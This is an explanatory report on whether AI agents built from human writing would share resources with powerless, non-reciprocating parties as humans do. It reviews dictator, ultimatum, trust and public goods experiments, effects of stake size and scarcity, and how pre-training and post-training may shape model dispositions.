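# Whether AI systems can be expected to share with the weak as humans do

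## The question and the concepts it needs

Suppose an agent has 100 units of something useful, such as money, food or computing time, and another party has none. The agent can give away any amount, from nothing to all 100 units. The other party cannot repay a gift or punish a refusal, nobody is watching, and the two will not meet again. People who face this choice often give something away, although they gain nothing material by it.

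The question is whether an AI agent built from human writing and human feedback would share as humans do, and whether it would keep sharing when resources are scarce, when the other party is powerless, or when the stakes are high, meaning that the agent or others really gain or lose a great deal by the choice. A non-reciprocating party is one that cannot or will not return a benefit or punish a harm. A single generous answer towards such a party would not settle much, because the question is about a prosocial disposition, a stable tendency to accept some loss for the benefit of others.

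The question already matters in practice. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, expect people to delegate decisions about splitting economic resources to language models, including decisions with higher stakes. The question also applies to a more distant case, in which AI systems hold far more power than humanity does. Some writers hope that such systems would spare humans if they had even slight kindness, which is a very small but non-zero concern for what existing weaker agents want.

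### From text predictor to agent

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever its predictions are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the resulting model a base model.

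A model trained to predict human writing could pick up human habits, because so much of that writing is about people making choices. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what both characters want and how someone in the man's position would weigh her interests against his own. Mean choices are as much a part of human writing as generous ones, so a base model should be able to portray a stingy character as readily as a generous one.

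The written record may also overstate how generously people behave. Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences and constraints* that telling a researcher one always shares costs much less than giving up half a day's wages to share. Human writing presumably contains many such claims, and a text predictor learns from them in the same way as from accounts of people who gave up something substantial.

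Pre-training can also shape a model's expectations about people. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the term "social prior" for a model's generalised expectations about its users' intentions, which the model may pick up from the writing of journalists, researchers and users. An agent that expects bad faith has less reason to trust a partner, even if the agent is otherwise generous.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, reward answers that human raters prefer, and reward correct results on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model can already simulate. On their account, rewarding a reply also strengthens other traits of the sort of character who would give it. Rewarding considerate replies might therefore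 also strengthen the sharing habits of considerate people. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they expect one of the arguments for it to weaken as post-training increases, because more training makes a model less similar to its base.

There is also a good case that post-training alters the human habits of models. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that it teaches models the behaviour people endorse, which often differs from how they behave. Raters approve of cooperative and fair replies, but people in real strategic dealings bluff and retaliate. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that training for reasoning may overwrite the heuristics and biases that shape human decisions, because it rewards correct answers. These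 pressures may affect sharing differently. Raters' approval probably favours an even split, but a model with long practice in finding optimal solutions might keep all 100 units, which is the textbook solution for a self-interested player in the opening case.

The last step is to turn the model into an agent. Developers connect it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and users set it goals in ordinary language. This changes what the model gives up when it shares. A person in an experiment gives away money she could have spent, while a model in a chat window that announces a gift of 30 points gives up nothing it could use. An agent that runs a client's business gives up progress towards the client's goal, and the units it holds usually belong to the client. If it refuses to share, the refusal may come from its instructions and reveal little about any concern for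 the other party.

### Why someone might give

Camerer and Fehr, in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, define social preferences as the way people rank different allocations of material payoffs to themselves and others. Self-interested people, in their usage, do not care about the outcomes of others. Suppose a woman gives away 30 of her 100 units. She might have any of these motives:

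- Altruism, a preference for helping others at a cost to oneself. She gives 30 because the other person will then be able to eat.
- Fairness, here a dislike of unequal outcomes. She gives 30 because 100 against nothing is too lopsided, and she would give nothing to someone who already had 100.
- Reciprocity, the answering of kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility. She gives 30 to the neighbour who helped her last week and nothing to the one who refused.
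- Concern for reputation. She gives 30 because the whole street will hear about it.

Some reciprocity is long-term self-interest. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* distinguishes "weak" reciprocity, in which a person returns favours in the hope of receiving more, from "strong" reciprocity, which needs no prospect of future reward. Concern for reputation can work like the weak kind, because third parties who hear of someone's good conduct may reward it later. *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* calls this indirect reciprocity. When nobody is watching, neither weak reciprocity nor concern for reputation gives a person a reason to share with a powerless stranger. Strong reciprocity gives one only if the stranger has already done that person a kindness, which leaves altruism and fairness as the other possible motives.

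The best-known model of fairness comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. As Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, explain, a person in this model loses satisfaction in proportion to any inequality, and minds being behind more than being ahead. For two people the formula is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is her own payoff, y is the other person's, and α (the dislike of being behind) is at least as large as β (the dislike of being ahead). In the opening case, each unit she gives costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2. Giving therefore pays, in her own terms, only if β is greater than one half, and in that case she carries on until the split is even. If β is below one half she gives nothing. The model has no room for a gift of 28.

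Fairness can also mean obeying a rule. Niszczota and Antoniou model this with a formula in which a person who gives less than the social norm loses γ(c* − c)², where c* is the norm, c is what she gives, and γ is the strength of her wish to comply. If the norm is 50 and γ is 1/44, her best choice is to give 28. The loss is small for a small shortfall but grows quickly as the shortfall increases, so she gives less than the norm but doesn't ignore it.

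### The games

Economists try to separate these motives with a few games, usually played for real money. The dictator game recreates the opening case in the laboratory. One player divides a sum, and the other must accept whatever share is left. Experimenters usually keep the players anonymous to each other, which reduces concern for reputation and repayment. Giving under these conditions is often read as altruism, but Bartoš and Levely caution that dislike of inequality and compliance with norms may also play a part.

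In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a division, and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing an offer of 20 out of 100 costs the responder 20 and the proposer 80. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive offer, so refusals measure how much people will give up to punish unfairness. Offers are harder to interpret, because a proposer may be generous or may simply fear a refusal. Researchers can compare these offers with gifts in the dictator game. The comparison bears directly on the treatment of the weak, because the two games differ only in whether the recipient can refuse.

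In the trust game, an investor with 100 units might send 40 to a trustee. The experimenter triples this to 120, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the trustee returns 60, the investor, who kept 60, finishes with 120. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. The trustee's choice resembles the one in a dictator game, except that the investor has first taken a risk that benefits the trustee, so it measures reciprocity (Bartoš and Levely call it trustworthiness). The amount the investor sends reflects trust, but also altruism and attitudes to risk.

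In the public goods game, members of a group choose how many points to put into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all of them, whether or not they contributed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses a common version with four players, 20 points each per round, and a return of 0.4 points to every player for each point in the pool. If everyone keeps their points, each has 20. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32. If one player free-rides by keeping all 20 while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. The game isolates players' willingness to give up points for a group when free-riding would earn them more. Repeated rounds can also show whether players keep contributing only as long as others do. In some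 versions, players can give up some of their own points to reduce a free-rider's payoff.

With two players, the public goods game is equivalent to a prisoner's dilemma. In Bin Tareaf's version, each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player receives more by defecting, whatever the other does. Over ten rounds, each player must also consider how the other will respond to their last move. The repeated game therefore tests reciprocity and retaliation between players who can hurt each other, so good conduct in it is weak evidence of how a player would treat someone who cannot hurt them back.

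### Four meanings of "match"

The claim that a model shares "as humans do" can mean several things. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that no single measure captures every kind of likeness to people. Four kinds matter for sharing: the same average, the same spread of behaviour, the same response when circumstances change, and the same reasons. This report uses these four to assess all the cases that follow.

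*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes the average of a set of answers from their spread. Simulated answers can have the same mean as human answers but cluster far more tightly around it, or have a differently shaped distribution. The paper adds a stricter standard, correctly predicting each person's answer, which matters for simulating survey respondents but not for the question here. Sameness of response is close to what *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) calls transfer, which is whether the links between people's traits and their later decisions also hold in the simulated population.

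An invented example shows how much these can differ. Two populations of 100 members both give 28 units out of 100 on average, in line with the average human gift of about 28% in pooled studies of the dictator game. Population A follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula, and 56 of its members have a β above one half. Everyone in population B follows the norm formula with γ at 1/44 and takes the norm to be half of any windfall, whatever the recipient owns.

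| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to a recipient with nothing | 56 members give 50, 44 give 0 | All 100 members give 28 |
| Average gift | 28 | 28 |
| Average gift if the recipient already holds 100 | 0 | 28 |
| Average gift if members learn that the norm is only 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Reason for giving | Dislike of unequal outcomes | Obedience to a norm |

A recipient who meets a random member of A has a 44% chance of getting nothing, while one who meets a member of B always gets 28. This difference matters for AI because many copies of one model may make the same decision in thousands of places. If that decision is to give little, there are no generous givers to make up for it.

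Matching how humans share is different from treating recipients well. A model that always gave half would treat its recipients fairly, but its gifts would differ from people's in both average and spread. A model that matched people perfectly would sometimes refuse to give, as people do.

Reasons are the hardest to establish, because researchers can observe only choices and have to infer what produced them. With language models, memory is another possible explanation. The classic games appear throughout the published literature, and a model may reproduce the known human result without working anything out. Bin Tareaf changes the payoffs so that the familiar result is no longer the profitable one, then checks whether the model's choices follow the new payoffs or repeat that result. Choices that follow the new payoffs show that the model is responding to the situation, but they aren't evidence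 of concern for the other player, since a purely self-interested player would follow the payoffs too.

Two groups can respond identically for different reasons. Both might stop giving once the recipient holds 100, one because the gap has closed and the other because the recipient is no longer in need. If the recipient held 100 but owed 150 for medicine, the first group would still stop and the second would keep giving. Each such test rules out some possible reasons, but no number of tests can identify a reason with certainty. The tests are still worth running because reasons are the best guide to what an agent will do in untested conditions, and an AI with real power over people would be in such conditions.

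## What people give to a stranger who cannot respond

The dictator game entered economics in 1986, when Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to divide $20 with another student. The students could either split the money evenly or keep $18 and give $2, and three-quarters chose the even split. In 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran the game for real money with a wider range of amounts, and their dictators gave about 20% on average. List (2007) reports in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* that many later experiments produced similar results, usually with more than 60% of people giving something.

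The usual benchmark is a 2011 meta-study by Christoph Engel, who pooled 131 papers. Flage's *Taking games* (2024) reports that 64% of dictators in Engel's data gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. Those who gave therefore parted with roughly 44% on average. Other researchers later found hundreds of wrong standard errors in the data set, but most of Engel's conclusions held after these were corrected. In most of the pooled experiments, half the participants decide and the other half only receive. In some, everyone does both, and people tend to give less.

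Few dictators give close to the average. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, had 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University each divide $10. A third gave nothing, 30% gave exactly half, and the rest were spread about evenly over the amounts in between.

Gifts also depend on the recipient. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman found that dictators gave 10.6% of their money to an anonymous student but 31.0% to the Red Cross. In *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, Bohnet and Frey varied how much first-semester economics students in Zurich knew about each other before dividing 13 Swiss francs.

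| What the players knew | Average gift | Gave exactly half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about each other | 26% | 25% |
| Dictator saw the recipient | 35% | 39% |
| Dictator also heard the recipient's name, origin, planned major and hobbies | 52% | 16% |
| Both saw each other | 50% | 71% |

In the third row the recipient could not identify the dictator, so dictators cannot have given more because they hoped for a later reward or feared a later reproach. Bohnet and Frey conclude that dictators had come to see the recipient as a particular person rather than a faceless stranger. The last two rows have almost the same average gift but very different spreads. Most dictators split the money evenly when they and the recipient could see each other, but their gifts varied widely when only the dictator could identify the other person. The groups were small (18 to 39 dictators), and the increase in the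 second row could be due to chance.

### What a dislike of inequality predicts

A dictator who follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives half if β is above one half and nothing if it is below. For a gift of g units out of 100, where g is no more than 50, her utility is

U(g) = (100 − g) − β(100 − 2g) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each unit she gives changes her utility by the same amount, 2β − 1. The prediction fits the two peaks in the Carnegie Mellon data but not the 37% of dictators who gave something in between. The trouble lies in the straight line: if the first unit is worth giving, so is the fiftieth. Intermediate gifts need a penalty that shrinks as the gap closes, so that at some point another unit is no longer worth its price. One option is to square the gap:

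U(g) = (100 − g) − b(100 − 2g)²

Her best gift is now 50 − 1/(8b), as long as that is above zero. With b at 1/176 she gives 28.

Niszczota and Antoniou's formula for obeying a norm also gives 28, with the norm at 50 and γ at 1/44. The two formulas match exactly for every gift, because the gap between the players is always twice the shortfall from an even split. When the recipient starts with nothing, researchers therefore cannot tell from gifts alone whether a person dislikes inequality in this way or obeys a rule to share equally. They have to change something else about the game, such as what the dictator may do or what the recipient will know.

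### When the dictator can also take

List changed what the dictator could do. He gave each player $5 and each dictator a further $5. In the baseline version, dictators could pass on any part of the extra $5. In two other versions, they could also take money from the recipient, up to $1 in one and up to $5 in the other. In a fourth version, players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, and dictators could then take up to $5. Nearly 170 students at the University of Maryland played as dictators, each in only one version.

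| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Earned money, could take up to $5 | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the Fehr–Schmidt model. The dictator begins $5 ahead, so a person with β above one half should give $2.50 in every version. A person with β below one half should give nothing in the first version and take as much as possible in the others. The share of givers should therefore stay near 71%, but it dropped to 10%. The model also does not account for where money comes from, but earning it changed behaviour a great deal. In the fourth version 31 of the 47 dictators neither gave nor took.

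Nicholas Bardsley had already run a similar experiment, published in 2008, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. There too, people became less willing to give once they could take. Engel's meta-study found no statistically significant effect of such an option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced that finding to the way Engel had coded the experiments. When they repeated the analysis, the option to take reduced giving by a statistically significant and economically important amount. The rest of Engel's results held up.

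List's explanation is that the usual game makes people feel they are expected to give. An experimenter hands a student some money and asks whether she would like to share it, and the most selfish thing she can do is give nothing. Once she can take $5, giving nothing looks fairly decent. On this reading, many people in the baseline game gave to avoid making the most selfish choice available.

Another explanation leaves more room for fairness. A dictator who is given the option to take the recipient's money may infer that she has a claim to the whole amount. She could then care about fairness as much as before but have a different idea of what is fair.

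The dictators did not become wholly selfish either. In the third version, at least half of them took less than the full $5 they could have taken. List thinks social preferences matter in these games, but not in the form used in the standard models.

People also show restraint in taking games, where the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible final payoffs are the same as in an ordinary dictator game. Flage pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money, compared with 27.5% in the ordinary game. The difference is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and its direction varies between studies. Flage discusses several possible causes: people may think taking is worse than withholding, they may feel giving money away as a loss but leaving it with the recipient as only a missed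 gain, or they may leave things as they are. The first has some direct support, because people in one experiment gave up some of their own money to avoid playing a taking game.

Giving to a stranger and leaving a stranger's property alone are partly separate habits. The students who had worked for their pay almost never gave anything, but most of them also took nothing. A test that only lets a model give won't show whether it leaves property alone, which may matter more to people who own something that a stronger party could use.

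### When the recipient would never know

Dana and colleagues changed what the recipient would know. After their dictators had decided how to divide the $10, the experimenters let them take $9 and leave instead, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear about the game.

A dictator who cares only about the final amounts should not accept $9 to leave with nothing for the recipient. A selfish dictator does better by keeping $10, and one who wants the recipient to have something can keep $9 and give the other $1. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, keeping everything is worth 10(1 − β), which is always more than the 9(1 − β) from leaving. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators took the $9, as did 9 of 21 in a second round of the experiment. Across both rounds, 17 of the 43 people who had planned to give left instead.

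The second study also included a private version, in which any gift would reach the recipient as an unexplained bonus for an unrelated task. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave this game. If people had left to escape a difficult choice, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, they should have left here as well. Dana and colleagues conclude that many dictators give what they think the recipient expects, and would rather the recipient expected nothing. They suggest a formula:

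U = X − m − a|l − m|

Here X is the sum, m is the gift, l is the gift the dictator believes the recipient expects, and a is how much she minds falling short of it. If a is above 1 she gives exactly l, and if it is below 1 she gives nothing. This allows intermediate gifts, such as $3 from a dictator who thinks the recipient expects $3. It also explains why some selfish people pay to leave. With l at $5, keeping all $10 is worth 10 − 5a to her, which is less than the $9 she gets by leaving whenever a is above 0.2.

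According to the formula, anyone who plans to give more than $1 should prefer to leave with $9, but 26 of the 43 givers stayed and let their gifts go through. In the private version, 13 of the 24 dictators still gave something, although the recipient would never know that anyone had made a choice. The average gift across all 24 was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary version run alongside, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. These private gifts are probably the most direct evidence here of concern for a stranger that does not depend on the stranger's opinion. But the group was small, and some dictators may have wanted to look good to the experimenters, who delivered the gifts.

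Double-blind designs try to remove the motive to impress the experimenters by preventing them from learning who gave what. When Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith used such a design in the 1990s, 62% of dictators kept everything, compared with 21% in the Forsythe experiment. But Bohnet and Frey also hid individual choices from the experimenters, and only 28% of their anonymous dictators kept everything. Gary Bolton and his colleagues attributed such differences mainly to the written instructions. It is therefore unsettled whether being observed by the experimenter has much effect on giving.

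### When people prefer not to know

Some people avoid finding out how their choice will affect someone else. In a typical experiment, the dictator can see that option A pays her $6 and option B pays her $5, but she can't see what each pays the recipient. A may pay the recipient $1 and B $5, or A may pay $5 and B $1, in which case A is better for both players. She can find out for free by clicking a button. Someone who cares about the recipient ought to click, because choosing A might cost the recipient $4 and gain her only $1.

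*Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments where people could choose whether to learn how their decision would affect someone else. In these experiments, 40% avoided the information, and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, who introduced this design in 2007, took it to show that people are partly trying to appear fair. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues find gaps in that inference in *What's moral wiggle room?* (2024). Dana and colleagues had treated several explanations as interchangeable, such as having an excuse, feeling less pressure to give and seeing the norm of fairness as less binding. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues separate three possible mechanisms: expected damage to one's image, a changed view of what the norm requires, and expected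 guilt. They also expect some people to use such excuses more than others, depending on how much they care about others and about their own image.

Whether people avoid the information to protect their image or to avoid guilt matters for the dispute over altruism. A person who fears only for her image need not care about the recipient. One who avoids the information because she would feel guilty does seem to care, at least enough that knowingly harming the recipient would bother her. The recipient may end up with $1 either way, but the second person would behave well if someone told her the consequences, while the first would do so only if others were watching.

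### Which people an AI would be matching

List, Dana and Bohnet ran their experiments with students in Maryland, Pittsburgh and Zurich, who divided small sums. Joseph Henrich and colleagues took similar games to 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reported average ultimatum offers from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, compared with about 44% typically in industrialised societies. Those offers partly reflect fear of refusal, but dictator games in a later round also varied widely, from about a quarter of the sum among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, to nearly half in a town in rural Missouri. Communities that relied more on markets tended to give more.

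Wealth alone does not explain such differences. In Flage's pooled taking games, participants from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, left more to recipients than participants from OECD countries did. Women left more than men. Non-students left more than students, so students are probably somewhat less generous than their societies as a whole.

An AI could give anything from a quarter to a half on average and still match some human population. Its training does not determine which population that is. Written text over-represents people who write a lot, and human ratings reflect the raters' views. Even within one group, what people do differs from what they approve of. When researchers asked students from the Zurich subject pool what would be fair in such a game, the most common answer was an even split, but only 25% of Bohnet and Frey's anonymous dictators gave half. If post-training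 teaches models the behaviour people endorse, as Shapira and colleagues argue, a model that always gives half would match those students' opinions much better than their behaviour.

How often people give depends at least as much on the situation as on the population studied. Among Maryland students, 71% gave when they could only give, and 10% gave when they could also take $5. An AI agent with access to someone's accounts or files can usually take as well as give, so the 10% figure is the closer comparison.

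## What people do when the sums are large or resources are short

The students in Maryland, Pittsburgh and Zurich were dividing small sums. Someone who gives away $3 of a $10 windfall loses very little, so the gift is weak evidence of what she would do with a year's income or the last food in the house.

Most researchers report only the share of a sum that a person gives, but the share, the amount and the sacrifice can move in different directions as the sum grows. If someone gives $3 of $10 but $2,000 of $10,000, her share falls from 30% to 20% while the amount becomes more than 600 times larger. The sacrifice depends on her circumstances, since $2,000 might pay for one person's holiday or half a year of another's rent.

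The formulas introduced earlier disagree about what should happen to that share. In the Fehr–Schmidt model it stays the same, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 changes nothing about which option is best. In the norm formula, with γ fixed at 1/44, the best gift is always 22 units short of half. She gives 28 out of 100 but 478 out of 1,000, and so comes closer to an even split as the sum grows. Suppose instead that she minds falling short by a given percentage equally at any stake. If S is the sum and s the share she gives, her utility might be

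U = S(1 − s) − 227(½ − s)²

She still gives 28 out of 100, but only 12 out of 200, and nothing once the sum passes 227. A 1993 theory by the economist Matthew Rabin also predicts that people will choose money over fairness if the sum is large enough. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) explain in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* that this is because the theory puts an upper limit on the satisfaction of acting fairly but not on the value of money.

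### Up to 1,600 hours' wages in Northeast India

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people would still refuse unfair offers when refusing meant giving up a lot of money. In the experiment, 916 villagers in Northeast India played the ultimatum game for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. To get plenty of unfair offers, the researchers told proposers that a responder who wants as much money as possible should accept anything above zero, and that a proposer facing such a responder should offer the minimum. The villagers' offers were low, as intended, averaging 19% according to *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), which repeated the design with language models. That is less than half the usual figure in industrialised societies.

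The refusal rates below, from Karagözoğlu and Urhan, are for participants who had not earned money in an earlier task. The last column gives the wages a responder would lose by refusing an offer of 20%.

| Stake | Worth in local wages | Offers refused | Cost of refusing a 20% offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 hours | 46% | 19 minutes |
| 200 rupees | 16 hours | 36% | 3.2 hours |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 hours | 20% | 32 hours |
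| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 hours | 0% | 320 hours |

Refusals fell even though proposers offered smaller shares at higher stakes. The last row covers only 24 responders at the highest stake, one of whom refused, according to a summary of the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). With a sample that small, the true refusal rate could be as high as a fifth. The summary also questions the ethics of nudging poor villagers towards offers that might cost them a year's income.

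A responder who accepts a bad offer to keep 320 hours' wages is declining to pay that much to punish the proposer, not becoming less generous. The proposers' offers are better evidence about sharing. With each increase in the stake, they offered a smaller share but more money. But these proposers had just read an argument for offering as little as possible, and they may have found it more persuasive when more money was involved. In Lisa Cameron's experiment in Indonesia, proposers were given no such argument. They first offered an average of 43% of 5,000 rupiah, and the share did not fall when the sum rose to 200,000 rupiah, about three months' wages.

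*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pools 31 comparisons between smaller and larger sums of real money, with 3,233 participants. Larger sums reduced the share offered in ultimatum games by only 0.017 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the Indian experiment alone, the paper calculates a drop of 0.27 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.62, so that experiment's evidence on offers is compatible with no effect. The paper does not cover refusals, so the main Indian finding is unaffected.

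In an ultimatum game, a larger sum gives the proposer a reason to offer a smaller share, because an even split costs more, and a reason to offer a larger one, because a refusal also costs more. In a dictator game the recipient can't refuse, so only the first reason applies. Larney and colleagues found that larger sums reduced the share given in dictator games by 0.145 standard deviations. That is a drop of four or five percentage points if the spread is similar to that in Flage's taking games, where a difference of eight points was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

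The drop also seemed to be larger when the sums were further apart. If the larger sum is r times the smaller one, the line Larney and colleagues fitted to the dictator games is

d = −0.048 + 0.243 · log₁₀(r)

where d is the drop in standard deviations. A hundredfold increase gives 0.44 and a thousandfold increase 0.68. The line is shaky, since it rests on 18 comparisons and the trend is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The median "high" stake in these dictator games was just $20. A language model that learned what normal giving looks like from published experiments will have learned it mostly from sums of that size.

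One experiment in the pool used much larger sums. Andreas Leibbrandt and colleagues had dictators in Bangladesh divide either about one day's wages or about a hundred days' wages. When the dictators gave from their own money, the larger sum reduced the share they gave by 1.10 standard deviations, by far the biggest effect in the pool. When they took from the recipient's money, the size of the sum made no detectable difference. Each version had only 45 participants, but the result fits the earlier evidence that giving to strangers and leaving their property alone are partly separate habits.

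People's predictions of their own behavior suggest that the share they give declines gradually as the sum grows. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, asked 524 Czech students how they would divide imaginary sums from about $1 to about $10,000. The average dictator gift fell from 28.3% to 23.3%, and the average ultimatum offer from 45.8% to 37.2%. No real money was at stake, so the students may have overstated their generosity.

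### Giving away a prize or a windfall

In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues asked 516 Spanish students to promise part of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. Each student could win one of three prizes, the largest of which was €1,000, about a month's average pay for someone under 25 in Spain.

| Prize | Average share promised | Average amount promised | Promised nothing |
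|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 48% | €2.40 | 21% |
| €100 | 26% | €26.19 | 35% |
| €1,000 | 22% | €219.88 | 18% |

When the prize was 200 times larger, people promised about 92 times as much. None of the formulas above fits this well. The share they promised fell, contrary to the Fehr–Schmidt model and the fixed-γ norm formula, but far more slowly than Rabin's reasoning or the percentage version suggests.

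The average share fell mainly because fewer students were very generous. Only 2% promised the whole prize when it was €1,000, about 30 percentage points fewer than when it was €5. About a tenth of the students promised exactly half at every prize level, and the proportion who promised nothing was no higher at €1,000 than at €5.

The cost to these students is harder to judge because they were promising money they did not have and had not been told their odds of winning. A student who thought she had a 1% chance of winning €1,000 would expect a promise of €220 to cost her €2.20. The €100 figures are the least comparable because the students in that group took part online, during the first week of Spain's 2020 lockdown, and promised money to a charity the researchers did not name. Students in the €5 and €1,000 groups made their promises in classrooms and usually chose a Jesuit charity, a natural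 choice at a Jesuit university.

*Altruism costs* separates what the donor pays from what the charity receives. People were less willing to donate when they had to pay more themselves, such as 600 Swedish kronor instead of 50, and more willing when the charity would receive more. The amount the charity received mattered less to them when the money was real than when it was hypothetical. A high price puts people off even when the donation would do a lot of good, and hypothetical questions probably exaggerate how much that good influences them.

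The largest gifts in this literature come from an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, with almost no conditions. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports that the average recipient spent more than $6,400 on purchases that helped other people, including just under $1,700 in donations to charities.

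The first figure includes any purchase that benefits others, such as a meal with friends, a sister's rent or a new roof for the family home. The buyer may enjoy these too or receive something in return later, so the charitable donations are a better guide to how people treat someone who gives nothing in return. Donations came to about 17% of the money, close to the 22% that the Spanish students promised out of €1,000.

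Reputation does not seem to explain the spending. The researchers asked half the participants to share their spending decisions on Twitter and the other half to keep them private. They had predicted that publicity would increase generosity, but the two groups were about equally generous. However, the private group still had to tell the researchers what they had bought, and people who have just received $10,000 from a generous stranger may feel they should pass some of it on. Recruitment could also have raised the figures. The team advertised a "mystery" experiment through the social media channels of TED, the conference organisation, according to Big Think. People who follow TED and volunteer for such experiments may well be more public-spirited than average.

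### Splitting a jackpot

In the British television show *Golden Balls*, two finalists each chose, at the same time, whether to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2011) analysed 574 such decisions. The average jackpot was £13,416, or more than $20,000, though half were £4,300 or less.

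Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split the jackpot. The rate was 73% when the jackpot was £500 or less and about 45% when it was larger. There was no clear further decline above roughly £1,500, although the largest jackpot was £100,150. For an average jackpot and an opponent with a 45% chance of splitting, stealing would bring in about £3,000 more on average than splitting, which was over seven weeks' median pay in Britain at the time.

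The high rate of splitting for £500 is surprising, because £500 is far more than most laboratory experiments offer. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts" because they looked trivial beside what the finalists might have won. In the early episodes, before contestants had seen much of the show, doubling the maximum possible jackpot raised the rate of splitting by more than 12 percentage points, with the actual jackpot held constant. People apparently judge whether a sum is worth being selfish for by comparing it with whatever other figure they have been shown. That would help explain why experiments with very different sums often give similar results.

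*Golden Balls* is a poor model of dealings with the powerless. Each finalist could leave the other with nothing, and reciprocity clearly mattered, since finalists were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show. Splitting also lost a finalist no money if the other player stole, so one who expected betrayal could split just to look decent on television. And the producers had picked the contestants for their characters. *Does stake size matter in trust games* describes a trust game in rural Bangladesh, played without a studio audience, which had similar results. Senders passed on a smaller share when the sums were larger, but most sent a substantial part even at very large stakes.

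### When there is less to go round

All these people were dividing a windfall, so however large it was, they could give some away and be no poorer than before. In a shortage, giving can endanger the giver. Someone with 100 units of food who needs 80 to get through the winter can give away 20 in reasonable safety, but giving any more puts her at risk. The recipient is probably short of food too, so gifts do more good at the same time as they become harder to make.

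Mild hardship makes little difference to whether people say they would give. *Altruism and the Link to Pro-social Pandemic Behavior* reports a survey on what people would donate from an unexpected €1,000. Of those who got by fairly easily on their income, 71.8% were willing to donate something, compared with 67.5% of those who had some difficulty. The share varied much more between countries, from 47% in Denmark to 86% in Italy. These are stated preferences, and the amounts were modest, with the median respondent willing to give 5%.

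*Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?* (2017), by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop, reports a field experiment in a Dutch city. The researchers delivered envelopes, some visibly containing cash, to the wrong addresses and recorded who passed them on. Rich households did so more often than poor ones. But the same banknote is worth more to a household struggling to pay its bills. Once the researchers allowed for this and for the other pressures of poverty, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

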